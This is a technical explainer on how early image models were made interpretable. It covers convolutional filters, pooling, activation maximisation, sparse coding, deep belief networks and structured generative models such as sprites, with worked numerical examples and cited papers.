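# How early image models were made interpretable: mapping learned features back to pixels

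## What a learned visual feature is, and why only the first layer can be read directly

Feature visualisation turns the internal parts of a trained image model into pictures that a person can inspect. The model is a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using example images. Between the input pixels and the output are internal units. Each unit computes a number from the image, and no engineer decided what that number would measure. A *feature* is a pattern that a unit, or a group of units, responds to. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, mostly studies single units, but turns to combinations of units where one unit responds to several unrelated patterns.

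In older vision systems, engineers designed the transformations of the image by hand and trained only a classifier on the result (Hadji and Wildes, 2018, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*), so someone who had written an edge detector knew that it detected edges. Neural networks learn the transformations too. The best known of these networks, AlexNet, had 650,000 units and 60 million weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a journal reprint of their 2012 paper). In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) called the lack of insight into such models deeply unsatisfactory, because without it the search for better models comes down to trial and error. Most of the numbers below come from their own network, a modified AlexNet.

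### Images, filters and feature maps

A program receives a colour image as an array of numbers with three axes: height, width and channel. Each pixel has one value each for red, green and blue, so a 224-by-224 image, the size Zeiler and Fergus used, contains 150,528 numbers. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) points out that order matters along the height and width axes, whereas the channel axis gives different views of the same place.

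A plain neural-network layer ignores how the pixels are arranged in the image. Each of its units multiplies every input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A convolutional layer preserves the arrangement by sliding a small grid of weights, called a *filter* or kernel, across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and sums the products. This operation is *convolution*, and the resulting grid of sums is the filter's *feature map*. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, it needs far fewer of them, and a high value in the map means the same thing wherever it occurs.

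Suppose a 3-by-3 filter whose rows are all −1, 0, 1 is applied to a greyscale image. On a patch whose rows are all 10, 10, 200, each row contributes 190, so the response is 570. The response is 0 on a uniform grey patch and −570 on a patch whose rows are all 200, 10, 10. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, and anyone can see this from its values.

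The map is usually smaller than the image. Dumoulin and Visin give its width as ⌊(*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*⌋ + 1, where *i* is the width of the input in pixels, *k* is the width of the filter, *p* is the number of zeros added on each side, *s* is the *stride* (how many pixels the filter moves at each step), and the brackets mean rounding down. For example, a 3-wide filter with a stride of 2 produces a 3-wide map from a 5-wide image with one zero added on each side.

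A filter applied to a colour image has a separate grid of weights for each channel. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels across three colour channels. Each filter therefore has 147 weights, and it produces one feature map.

### Reading the first layer

A 7-by-7 filter with three channels has the same format as a 7-by-7 colour image. Rescaling the weights to the displayable range, with zero at mid-grey, turns the filter into a small picture. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives the usual justification: the first-layer response is a direct inner product of weights and pixels, so the displayed weights show which pattern raises it.

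Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) state in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that, among all inputs of a fixed norm, the one that maximises a first-layer unit's weighted sum is proportional to the filter itself. The norm is the square root of the summed squares of the input's values, roughly its overall contrast. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum *w* · *x* of a filter *w* and an input *x* can never exceed ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖, and it reaches that bound only when *x* points in the same direction as *w*.

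The pictures are often easy to describe. In *Looking at parameters*, a handout from a university course, Fleuret labels one AlexNet filter as responding to a round green spot on red, another to a diagonal red strip on blue, and several to stripes. What the filters detect depends partly on the training data. Erhan and colleagues describe stroke detectors in models trained on handwritten digits and edge detectors in models trained on patches of natural images. The 2021 survey therefore probably overstates the case when it claims that first-layer filters always contain oriented edges and, for colour input, opposing colours, whatever the architecture or training data.

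Even a filter that is easy to read reduces the 147 numbers in a patch to one, so the patch can change in 146 independent directions without changing the weighted sum. This is called *invariance*, meaning that the response stays the same when the input changes in certain ways. We can work out a first-layer unit's invariances from its weights, but this becomes very hard for units in higher layers. A single picture of the input that produces a unit's strongest response does not reveal its invariances.

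### What ReLU and max pooling discard

After each convolution, Zeiler and Fergus's network applies a *ReLU* (rectified linear unit), the function max(*x*, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the example above, the response of −570 to the reversed edge becomes 0, the same as the response to the blank patch, so anything that depends on this map alone can no longer distinguish the two.

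*Max pooling* then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. In the first layer the regions are 3 by 3 and lie two steps apart, so they overlap slightly. The output doesn't record where the largest value was, so a maximum of 570 in the top left corner of a region gives the same output as a maximum of 570 in the bottom right. Designers want this because it makes the network invariant to small shifts of the image, but it also means that the outputs alone do not determine the inputs. Zeiler and Fergus call the operation non-invertible, and their method works around this by storing the position of each maximum in a *switch*.

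The layer as a whole can lose less information than a single filter does, though, because one filter can keep what another drops. The first layer ends in 96 maps of 55 by 55 values, or 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the image had. If the layer also contains the mirrored filter, with rows of 1, 0, −1, that filter gives 570 exactly where the original gives zero, and the two together restore the sign. *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) formalizes this kind of reasoning by computing lower bounds on how far apart two different inputs must remain after rectification and pooling, and by deriving sufficient conditions for a layer to be invertible. In its experiments on handwritten digits and image patches, algorithms for phase recovery (reconstructing a signal from magnitudes alone) inverted pooling layers.

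A single activation does not determine the patch that caused it, but the activations of the whole layer may come close to determining the image. The last convolutional stage, however, reduces an image of 150,528 numbers to 9,216 (256 maps of 6 by 6). Any continuous function that does this must give some different images the same output. This does not establish whether many photographs share an output, since photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrays.

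### Why a second-layer filter is not a picture

The second layer convolves in the same way as the first, but its input is the 96 pooled feature maps instead of three colour planes. Each second-layer filter therefore has 96 channels of 5 by 5 weights, or 2,400 weights in total. A screen has only red, green and blue channels, so it cannot show the whole filter directly as a single colour image.

One can print the channels side by side as small grey grids. Fleuret does this for a version of AlexNet whose second-layer filters have 64 channels, and concedes that it is difficult to understand the function of the units from the result. There are many grids, and each is hard to interpret on its own. A bright square in the seventeenth grid means that the unit's response rises when feature map 17 has a high value at that spot, but to relate this to pixels, a reader must already know what map 17 responds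 to.

In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) count this missing context among the main barriers to reading hidden weights, and they offer a quick workaround. They use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by a few additive components, to reduce the many channels to three, few enough to show in a false-colour picture. These pictures show that the weights have an orderly spatial structure, but they show much less about what the unit does in the network.

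A more ambitious approach is to substitute the first-layer filters into the second-layer unit's weights. Map 17 comes from a filter that *is* a picture, so one could replace each entry in grid 17 with that picture, multiplied by the weight, and add everything up. This would be exactly right if the layers only convolved. If *W* is the first layer's weights and *v* is the second-layer unit's, then *v* · (*Wx*) = (*vW*) · *x*, and the second-layer unit would be a larger first-layer filter. ReLU and pooling break this equality because the image determines which first-layer responses pass through ReLU and which positions supply the maxima in pooling.

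Multiplying weights across layers while ignoring the nonlinearities can hide real influences between units. Voss and colleagues give an example from InceptionV1, a later image classifier. One of its units responds to boundaries between high-frequency and low-frequency regions, such as fine texture against a smooth surface, whichever side the texture is on. Units two layers earlier that detect high frequencies excite it in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. When the weights are multiplied, these two effects cancel, so the earlier units appear to have no influence on the boundary detector.

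A second-layer unit also depends on more of the image. The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the input image that can affect it. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a first-layer filter has a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels, and a pooled value has one of 11 by 11. Neighbouring pooled values are four pixels apart in the image, so a 5-by-5 filter applied to them covers 27 by 27 pixels, or 2,187 numbers in colour. According to Hadji and Wildes, this growth in receptive fields lets higher layers represent parts of objects and eventually whole ones. It also lets a unit respond strongly to patches that have little in common pixel by pixel.

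### Classifiers and generative models

The networks discussed so far are *classifiers*, models that map pixels to labels. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes an image and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each class of object in the ImageNet collection. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label. The network has no way to produce an image, and training doesn't require it to.

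A *generative model* specifies how the pixels of an image arise from *latent variables*, which are unobserved quantities that the model infers to explain the image. A generative model of faces might have one latent variable for the direction of the light and another for the turn of the head, or it might have several hundred on/off units with no assigned meaning. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) suggest in *Representation Learning* that a learning algorithm's success depends on how much its representation entangles or hides the factors that explain the variation in the data. Latent variables are an obvious place to look for those factors, but a model can fit its data well without separating them.

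The restricted Boltzmann machine is a generative model with only two layers, one of pixels and one of hidden units. Hidden unit *j* switches on with probability σ(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ), where the *x*ᵢ are the pixels, *b*ⱼ is the unit's bias and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To generate an image from the hidden units, the model switches pixel *i* on with probability σ(*b*ᵢ + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ), where the *h*ⱼ are the states of the hidden units. Both formulas use the same weights, so a hidden unit's weights are both the template it compares with an image and the pattern it adds when the model generates one. Stacking such machines gives a deep belief network, one of the models that Erhan and colleagues studied. Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, trained a multi-layer generative model on small colour pictures from the web and reported features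 resembling those of the human visual cortex. Other generative models separate the two directions. An auto-encoder, for example, has an encoder that maps the image to a feature vector and a separate decoder that maps the vector back.

### Four ways to show a feature in pixel space

Researchers who write of mapping features back to pixels may mean any of four operations: displaying weights, projecting the response to a real image, synthesising a preferred image, or sampling from a generative model. At the first layer, each operation essentially returns the filter. The displayed weights are the filter, and projecting one response gives a scaled copy of it at the location of the response. The preferred patch is proportional to the filter, by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, and in a restricted Boltzmann machine the filter is what the hidden unit contributes to the pixels. At higher layers the operations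 give different pictures, so it matters which one a researcher used.

Displaying a unit's weights shows exactly how it combines its direct inputs, and requires no test image. Above the first layer, however, those inputs are the previous layer's outputs rather than pixels.

In projection, the researcher runs a photograph through the network, picks one activation, and traces it back to the pixels to find what in that image activated the unit. Another photograph may activate the same unit for a different reason, so Zeiler and Fergus show the nine strongest activations of a feature map instead of only the top one.

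In synthesis, which requires no photograph, the researcher searches all possible pixel arrays for one that makes the unit respond as strongly as possible. Erhan and colleagues named this procedure activation maximisation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the target as *x*\* = arg maxₓ *a*(θ, *x*), where *a* is the unit's activation and θ is the trained weights, which stay fixed while the image changes. The resulting image may not resemble anything a camera could record.

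Sampling requires a generative model. One fixes a latent variable, lets the others vary, and has the model produce images; where the latent variables fully determine the picture, one renders it directly. The question here is what the variable contributes to images that are probable under the model. Bayes' rule makes the difference from synthesis precise. For an on/off unit *h*,

*p*(*h* = 1 | *x*) = *p*(*x* | *h* = 1) *p*(*h* = 1) / *p*(*x*).

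Sampling draws images from *p*(*x* | *h* = 1). Synthesis looks for the image that maximises *p*(*h* = 1 | *x*), which by Bayes' rule equals *p*(*x* | *h* = 1) *p*(*h* = 1) / *p*(*x*). Dividing by *p*(*x*) favours images that are rare overall. Erhan and colleagues show that the two methods should agree when the images sampled with the unit on cluster tightly around a single image, but nonlinearities could easily make this condition false.

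Projections and samples are the easiest to confuse, since both can look like a plausible fragment of a dog or a keyboard. Zeiler and Fergus warn that their projections are not samples, because a classifier involves no generative process. Much of a projection's plausibility comes from the input photograph.

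## Displayed filters and samples from the model, 1996 to 2009

Some generative models form an image by adding patterns together, so the patterns they learn are themselves images. One such model is sparse coding, which represents an image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to natural scenes to try to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond as they do.

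### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

Their model describes a small image patch *I* as

*I*(*x*, *y*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*).

Each φᵢ is a *basis function*, a pattern as large as the patch, and the coefficient *a*ᵢ is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The basis functions stay the same for all patches, while the coefficients change from one patch to the next. Leaving out a scaling constant, training minimises

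*E* = Σₓ,ᵧ [*I*(*x*, *y*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ φᵢ(*x*, *y*)]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, weighted by λ. One of the functions Olshausen and Field used for *S* is log(1 + *a*²). With this function, two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, whereas a single coefficient of √2, which has the same sum of squares, gives log 3 ≈ 1.10. The penalty is therefore lower when a patch is described with a few large coefficients than with many small ones.

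For each patch, the algorithm finds the coefficients that minimise *E*, and after every 100 patches it adjusts the basis functions slightly to reduce the average error. Olshausen and Field trained 192 basis functions on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the great majority of the functions had become localised, oriented patterns, each selective for detail at a particular scale.

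Physiologists had already found these three properties in the *simple cells* of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. One theory held that simple cells have these properties because they encode natural scenes efficiently. If so, an algorithm whose only goals are to preserve the image and use few coefficients should learn similar features. Earlier algorithms had failed to produce a complete set with all three properties. The experiment was a test of this theory, so success meant learning features that resembled those in the cortex. It did not test whether a person could interpret the features of an artificial system.

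Olshausen and Field based their comparison to simple cells partly on measurements. The learned functions had an average bandwidth (the range of scales that each one covers) of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells, and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2. They considered this reasonably similar. They also mapped each coefficient's response to single spots at every position. This mattered because a basis function shows what a coefficient adds to an image, which could differ from what activates the coefficient. The response maps were very similar to the basis functions, though the coefficients were somewhat more selective than the basis functions alone would suggest.

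Principal components analysis, an older method, shows how a displayed filter can mislead. It finds mutually orthogonal patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible. Its first few patterns on natural patches also look oriented, but Olshausen and Field point out that the method produces identical-looking patterns from images with randomised phases, a kind of noise that contains no edges. They tested their own algorithm more strictly by composing artificial images from known sparse elements, such as single pixels or gratings, and the algorithm recovered those elements.

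Resemblance to the cortex is a limited criterion for judging models. Olshausen and Field thought that several other learning algorithms could reach similar results, so meeting the criterion does little to single out one model. They also argued that a network could run their algorithm using only local information, but later modellers disputed this because each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of many distant neurons. The criterion also works best for the first layer, which was already the easiest to interpret. Olshausen and Field wrote that the complex responses of later visual stages remained "a challenge".

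### Parts of faces

In 1999, non-negative matrix factorisation used a different constraint to produce features that were easy to name. The technique, which Voss and colleagues later used to compress weights, puts the training images in the columns of a matrix *V* and approximates it by a product *WH*. The columns of *W* are basis images, and each column of *H* lists how much of each basis image goes into one face. No entry of *W* or *H* may be negative, so the model can only add basis images, not subtract them.

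From 2,429 small frontal photographs of faces, the method learned 49 basis images, including several versions of mouths and noses in different places. Principal components of the same photographs looked more like distorted whole faces. Principal component analysis can draw a face by adding one whole-face pattern and subtracting another. Because the patterns can cancel each other, a single one has little meaning of its own.

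The evidence here was that people could recognise features such as noses. It also depended on the faces having been aligned by hand, which put the noses in nearly the same pixels in every image. The method's inventors did not claim that it would find parts in images of objects seen from very different viewpoints, which they expected to require several layers of hidden variables. Parts also fit poorly with the efficient-coding argument that coefficients should be as independent as possible, because a face with a nose nearly always has a mouth.

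### Generating digits from a deep belief network

The restricted Boltzmann machine, the building block of a deep belief network, assigns an *energy* to every combination of pixels *x* and on/off hidden units *h*:

*E*(*x*, *h*) = −Σᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ − Σᵢ *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − Σⱼ *b*ⱼ*h*ⱼ, with *p*(*x*, *h*) = exp(−*E*(*x*, *h*)) / *Z*.

Low energy means high probability, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Switching on hidden unit *j* lowers the energy by *b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. The unit is therefore exp(*b*ⱼ + Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ) times as likely to be on as off, which gives the formula with σ from the previous section.

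Training the machine involves comparing how often pixel *i* and hidden unit *j* are on together when the pixels hold a training image with how often they are when the model generates freely. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ goes up if they are on together more often with training images, and down if this happens more often during free generation. To generate freely, the model updates the two layers in turn repeatedly (*Gibbs sampling*) until the process settles. This takes too long in practice, so *contrastive divergence* stops after a few rounds.

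Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, stacked these machines with a greedy procedure. They trained the first layer on the images, froze its weights, then used its hidden activity as the data for the next layer, and so on. Under idealised conditions, each new layer can only raise a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the training data. Training with contrastive divergence does not have this guarantee, but Hinton and colleagues found that it worked well.

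Their network had 784 pixel units, two layers of 500 units and a top layer of 2,000 units connected to ten label units, one for each digit. After a further round of training that adjusted all the layers, it misclassified 1.25% of the test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The best competing general-purpose method, a support vector machine, misclassified 1.4%.

To find out what the network represented, Hinton and colleagues had it generate images. They held one label unit on, ran Gibbs sampling between the top layer and the layer below it, and then made a single pass down to the pixels. They generated ten images for each digit this way, with 1,000 rounds of sampling between images. In a second experiment, they started from a random image and looked at the pixels every 20 rounds so they could watch the network's state develop. They called this looking into the network's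 mind and insisted that "mind" was "not intended to be metaphorical". On their account, a mental state is a hypothetical outside world in which the internal representation would be a correct perception, and the generated image depicts that world.

The images show which pictures the network as a whole assigns high probability for the label 2, but not what any one of the 2,000 top units contributes. People also supplied the class labels during training, so the experiment did not test whether the hidden units had found meaningful categories on their own.

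### From edges to object parts

A network of this kind must learn the same edge detector separately at every position in the image, which makes it hard to scale to larger images. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) shared each filter across all positions, as convolutional classifiers do. They also wanted max pooling, but ordinary max pooling only computes the largest value in a region and gives no rule for generating the region's values from that maximum.

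*Probabilistic max pooling* supplies such a rule. It divides each feature map into blocks of, say, 2 by 2 units. At most one unit in a block may be on, and the pooling unit above is on exactly when one of them is. A block of four units therefore has five possible states. If *I*ⱼ is the signal that unit *j* receives from the image, then

*p*(unit *j* on) = exp(*I*ⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(*I*ₖ)), and *p*(all off) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ exp(*I*ₖ)).

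With signals of 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first unit is on with probability 0.65, each of the others with probability 0.09, and the whole block is off with probability 0.09. A signal from the layer above adds the same amount to all four, which makes the pattern more likely to be present somewhere in the block, but its position still depends on the evidence from below. The model infers this position, unlike Zeiler and Fergus's switches, which store the position of a maximum.

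Lee and colleagues first trained two layers on natural scenes. The 24 first-layer filters became oriented edges only when training included a penalty that kept most units off, so this result depended on sparsity, as Olshausen and Field's did. Many of the 100 second-layer features responded to contours, corners and surface boundaries. Lee and colleagues displayed each of these as a weighted sum of first-layer filters.

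Lee and colleagues then kept a first layer trained on natural scenes and trained two new layers on up to 100 images of one kind of object, such as faces, cars, elephants or chairs. In their pictures, the second-layer features look like parts of the object, and the third layer combines these into larger configurations. The training images had no labels for the positions of objects or parts, but people had sorted them by category, and a model trained only on faces has little to learn except the structure of faces. When they mixed four categories, the second layer learned some parts specific to one category and others shared by several, while the third-layer features were more category-specific.

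Besides judging the features by eye, they measured how well each feature in networks trained on faces, motorbikes and cars could pick out its own category among the three. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of the selected images that belong to the category, and *recall* is the share of the category's images that the feature selects. A perfect feature scores 1, and one that selects images at random would score about a third if the three categories were equally common.

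| Average score of a single feature | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

The increase is large and appears in all three categories. But the score measures whether a feature responds more to faces than to cars, and a feature could do that without corresponding to a nose or anything else nameable. The figures are probably also slightly inflated, because Lee and colleagues summarised each feature's activity with the settings that made it most informative about the category.

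Another experiment tested whether the upper layers influence the lower ones. Lee and colleagues blacked out the left half of new face images. After a single upward pass, the second layer hardly responded in the blacked-out half. After 20 rounds of Gibbs sampling, in which the third layer could send signals down, second-layer features appeared there too. The single upward pass served as a control, showing that the filled-in features came from the third layer. The published pictures are selected examples. *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks* (Lee, Grosse and colleagues, 2011), a journal version, calls the result a proof of concept that might not compete with specialised face-completion programs.

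### Three pictures of one unit

The weighted sum that Lee and colleagues used for their second-layer pictures comes from a 2008 paper by Lee and two co-authors, who found corner detectors with it. For example, if patches are 4 by 4 pixels and a second-layer unit has a weight of 1 on each of two first-layer filters, A for a vertical edge and B for a horizontal one, the unit's picture is A + B, added pixel by pixel.

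```
  Filter A          Filter B           A + B
 0  0  0  0       0 -1 -1 -1       0 -1 -1 -1
-1  1  0  0       0  1  1  1      -1  2  1  1
-1  1  0  0       0  0  0  0      -1  1  0  0
-1  1  0  0       0  0  0  0      -1  1  0  0
```

The sum looks like the top left corner of a bright object. When the input is such a corner, with pixels of 1 inside the object and 0 outside, each filter responds with 3, so the total is 6. A straight vertical edge with twice the contrast (0 in the first column and 2 everywhere else) gives 6 for filter A and 0 for filter B, the same total. If the network consisted only of weighted sums, the supposed corner detector would respond equally to a corner and a strong straight edge.

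The networks of the time passed each first-layer response through σ, which levels off near 1. The corner then gives σ(3) + σ(3) ≈ 1.91 and the straight edge gives σ(6) + σ(0) ≈ 1.50. So the unit does respond more strongly to the corner, because a very strong response from one filter cannot make up for a missing response from the other. The weighted sum omits σ. It also omits weak connections if it includes only the strongest filters, as was usual. Twenty connections of −0.05 together have as much weight as one of the two strong ones, but they would not appear in the picture.

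Erhan and colleagues compared this method with two others in 2009. One was to hold the unit on, as Hinton and colleagues had done with a label, and average the images that the network generated. The other was the first form of activation maximisation, which searched for the image of a fixed norm that maximised the total input to the unit. Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, repeatedly moved the image a small step in the direction that increased this total fastest, and rescaled it after each step to the average norm of the training images. Without a fixed norm, the search could often increase the total just by raising the contrast.

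Activation maximisation and the weighted sum agree when σ has the same slope at every first-layer filter's current response. The gradient of the second-layer unit's input with respect to the image is a sum of first-layer filters, each multiplied by its weight and by that slope. In the example, both slopes are 0.25 on a blank image, so the first step adds the corner pattern A + B. On the strong straight edge, the slope for filter A is only about 0.0025, so the gradient consists almost entirely of filter B and the search adds the missing horizontal edge.

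Erhan and colleagues tried the methods on a three-layer deep belief network and a three-layer stack of denoising auto-encoders. A denoising auto-encoder learns to restore its input from a corrupted copy, and a stack of them offers no way of drawing samples comparable to the deep belief network's. The researchers trained both kinds of network on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and on 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from Olshausen and Field's collection of natural images.

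On the second layer of the digit network, the three methods produced related but different images. The average sample nearly always looked like a digit or two digits superimposed, because the other hidden units also contribute to it. Activation maximisation produced sharper patterns, and the weighted sum tended to recover only parts of them. Erhan and colleagues thought activation maximisation might represent a single unit more accurately, but acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods.

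They checked how much the result depended on the starting image by running the search from nine random starts for each unit. Most runs ended in roughly the same pattern with nearly the same activation. This surprised them, because a third-layer unit's activation can mathematically have many separate peaks. They also fed each unit's best pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly the other units in the layer responded. Most patterns were fairly specific to the unit they came from.

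Both results held for small images, but on 20 by 20 pixel patches of natural images, the search no longer converged on a single pattern and the average of the samples became impossible to interpret. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and tiny patches had worked only because they were simple. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* reports that, for large classifiers of photographs, a search for high activation alone often produces unrecognisable high-frequency patterns. Later researchers therefore added constraints favouring natural-looking images.

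The same experiments cast doubt on judging a model by its resemblance to the cortex. The first layer of the deep belief network trained on natural patches lacked the tidy, localised edges of a simple cell, but its second layer contained both such edges and gratings. Erhan and colleagues remarked that they might have dismissed the model if they had looked only at its first layer.

### Charting the surroundings of the best image

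Even a reliable best image does not show a unit's invariances. Suppose a unit adds the squared responses of two striped filters offset by a quarter of a cycle. As a striped pattern slides past, the two responses are *r* cos φ and *r* sin φ, where *r* depends on the contrast and φ is the position of the stripes within the cycle. The sum of their squares is *r*² at every position, so the unit has a whole circle of best images. Activation maximisation returns only the one nearest its starting point.

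Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed tools for units of this type, whose response is a quadratic function of the pixels. They first find the image of a given norm that produces the largest response. No small change that preserves the norm can increase the response further, but some changes reduce it much less than others. The directions in which the response falls most slowly are the unit's approximate invariances. Animating the image along these directions often shows a change that a person can describe. For one unit on the project page, *analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, the first five invariances amount to changes in phase, rotation, position, curvature and size.

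A unit's response in a deep network is not quadratic, but a quadratic function can approximate it near the image that excites it most. Zeiler and Fergus credit Quoc Le and colleagues with doing this in 2010, by computing the second derivatives of the response numerically. Zeiler and Fergus object that the invariances of higher layers are too complex for such an approximation. The 2019 survey mentions a unit in a photograph classifier that responds to both human and lion faces. Examining small changes around the human face that excites the unit most would not reveal its response to lions.

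## Probabilistic image models with named parts, shapes and layers, 1999 to 2013

Researchers use activation maximisation and the other methods above to find out what a trained unit responds to. Other researchers built *structured image models*, in which they decided what each latent variable would mean before training began. One variable might hold an object's position, another its shape and a third its colours, and a fixed rule turns these values into pixels. If such a model works as intended, nobody has to interpret its variables after training.

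### A prior and a renderer

Such models have a common form, which Williams (2023), in *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, writes as

*p*(*x*) = ∫ *p*(*z*) *p*(*x* | *z*) d*z*.

Here *x* is the image and *z* is all the latent variables, with a sum replacing the integral for discrete ones. The *prior* *p*(*z*) gives the probability of each scene before anyone has seen the image. The *likelihood* *p*(*x* | *z*) renders the scene into pixels, usually with some noise. Each object can have its own variables for shape, texture and pose, and others describe the camera and lighting. Interpreting an image means inferring *z* from *x* with Bayes' rule, which makes *p*(*z* | *x*) proportional to *p*(*z*) *p*(*x* | *z*).

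According to Williams, this structure makes a model interpretable and editable. If a model generates a bedroom from an undivided vector, it is hard to change only the colour of the bedspread.

A three-pixel image is enough to show how the reverse step works. Let the background be *b* = (5, 5, 5), and let the *sprite*, a flat picture of an object, be *s* = (9, 9, 9). The mask *m* = (0, 1, 1) marks the pixels where the sprite covers the background. The renderer computes

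*x*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *m*ᵢ)*b*ᵢ,

which gives the image (5, 9, 9).

Recovering the scene from the image is harder, because all eight possible masks can produce (5, 9, 9). With the mask (0, 0, 0), for example, the whole picture is background, and *b* is (5, 9, 9). Even with the correct mask, the image doesn't show the background behind the sprite, so (5, 0, 7) fits as well as (5, 5, 5). These explanations all have the same likelihood, so any preference among them must come from the prior.

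If the prior requires each layer to have one uniform value, two explanations remain. Either a bright sprite with mask (0, 1, 1) is on a dark background, or a dark sprite with mask (1, 0, 0) is on a bright one. If the prior gives the first mask a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.1, and treats all intensities alike, the bright sprite has a posterior probability of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The assumptions about what objects look like therefore determine whether the variable the designer named "sprite" ends up describing the object in front.

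### Separating an object from its position

Clustering algorithms sort images into groups and represent each group by a typical image, or prototype. They work badly when the same object appears in different places. The images (9, 5, 5), (5, 9, 5) and (5, 5, 9) show one bright dot at three positions, but their average is a uniform grey of about 6.3.

Frey and Jojic (1999), in *Learning Mixture Models of Images and Inferring Spatial Transformations*, made the transformation a latent variable. To generate an image, their model picks a cluster *c* and a transformation *T* from a list that the user provides, such as all possible shifts. It adds noise to the cluster's prototype μ, applies the transformation and then adds a second kind of noise. The first noise moves with the object, so it can account for blinking eyes or the clutter around a head. The second stays fixed relative to the camera and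 can account for reflections in a window. If Φ and Ψ are the covariances of the two kinds of noise, then

*p*(*x* | *T*, *c*) = N(*x*; *T*μ, *T*Φ*T*ᵀ + Ψ),

where N is a Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance.

The model is trained by *expectation–maximisation*, which alternates between two steps. The first step computes the probability of every combination of cluster and transformation for each image, given the current prototypes. The second step shifts the images back and averages them into new prototypes, weighting each possible shift by its probability. In the three-pixel case, this lines up all three images and the dot reappears.

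In *Transformation-Invariant Clustering Using the EM Algorithm* (2003), a longer account, Frey and Jojic applied the method to 230 noisy electron-microscope images of 140 by 56 pixels, allowing all 7,840 possible shifts. Four runs from different random starts produced nearly the same picture. Judging by eye, they found that it showed details missing from the plain average and was sharper than an average taken after aligning every image to the first. They argued that the details were probably real because the model had only one more parameter than the plain average, which left little room for overfitting.

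They also measured classification errors on synthetic 9-by-9-pixel patterns that could appear at 25 positions. For a given number of training images, their model made fewer errors than ordinary mixture models with up to 40 components. But the test favoured their model because the patterns within a class differed only by shifts and noise, which are the variations it assumes.

### Layers that cover one another

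*Flexible sprites* combine the shift with the mask from the three-pixel example. *Learning Flexible Sprites in Video Layers* (Jojic and Frey, 2001) models each video frame as a stack of moving objects that can hide one another. Each sprite has an appearance map and a mask, both probabilistic, so the object can change somewhat from frame to frame. For every layer of every frame, the algorithm infers which sprite is present, where it is, which pixels it covers and its appearance, including any hidden parts. The user provides only the video, the number of layers and the number of sprites.

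Video helps with the ambiguity in the three-pixel example, because a moving object uncovers background that it hid earlier. Jojic and Frey used this to let a user remove an object from a video by clicking on it. Such an edit is also a good test of whether a variable is named correctly. If a layer represents a walking person, deleting it should leave the street behind them intact. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in *Deformable Sprites for Unsupervised Video Decomposition*, where they fit sprites to each video separately and apply edits made on a sprite to the video's frames.

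### Image grammars

Image grammars add parts, which sprites lack, by describing a scene roughly as a linguist describes a sentence, with objects made of parts and parts made of simpler patterns. Tu, Chen, Yuille and Zhu developed this approach in *Image Parsing* (2005), and Zhu and Mumford extended it in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2006).

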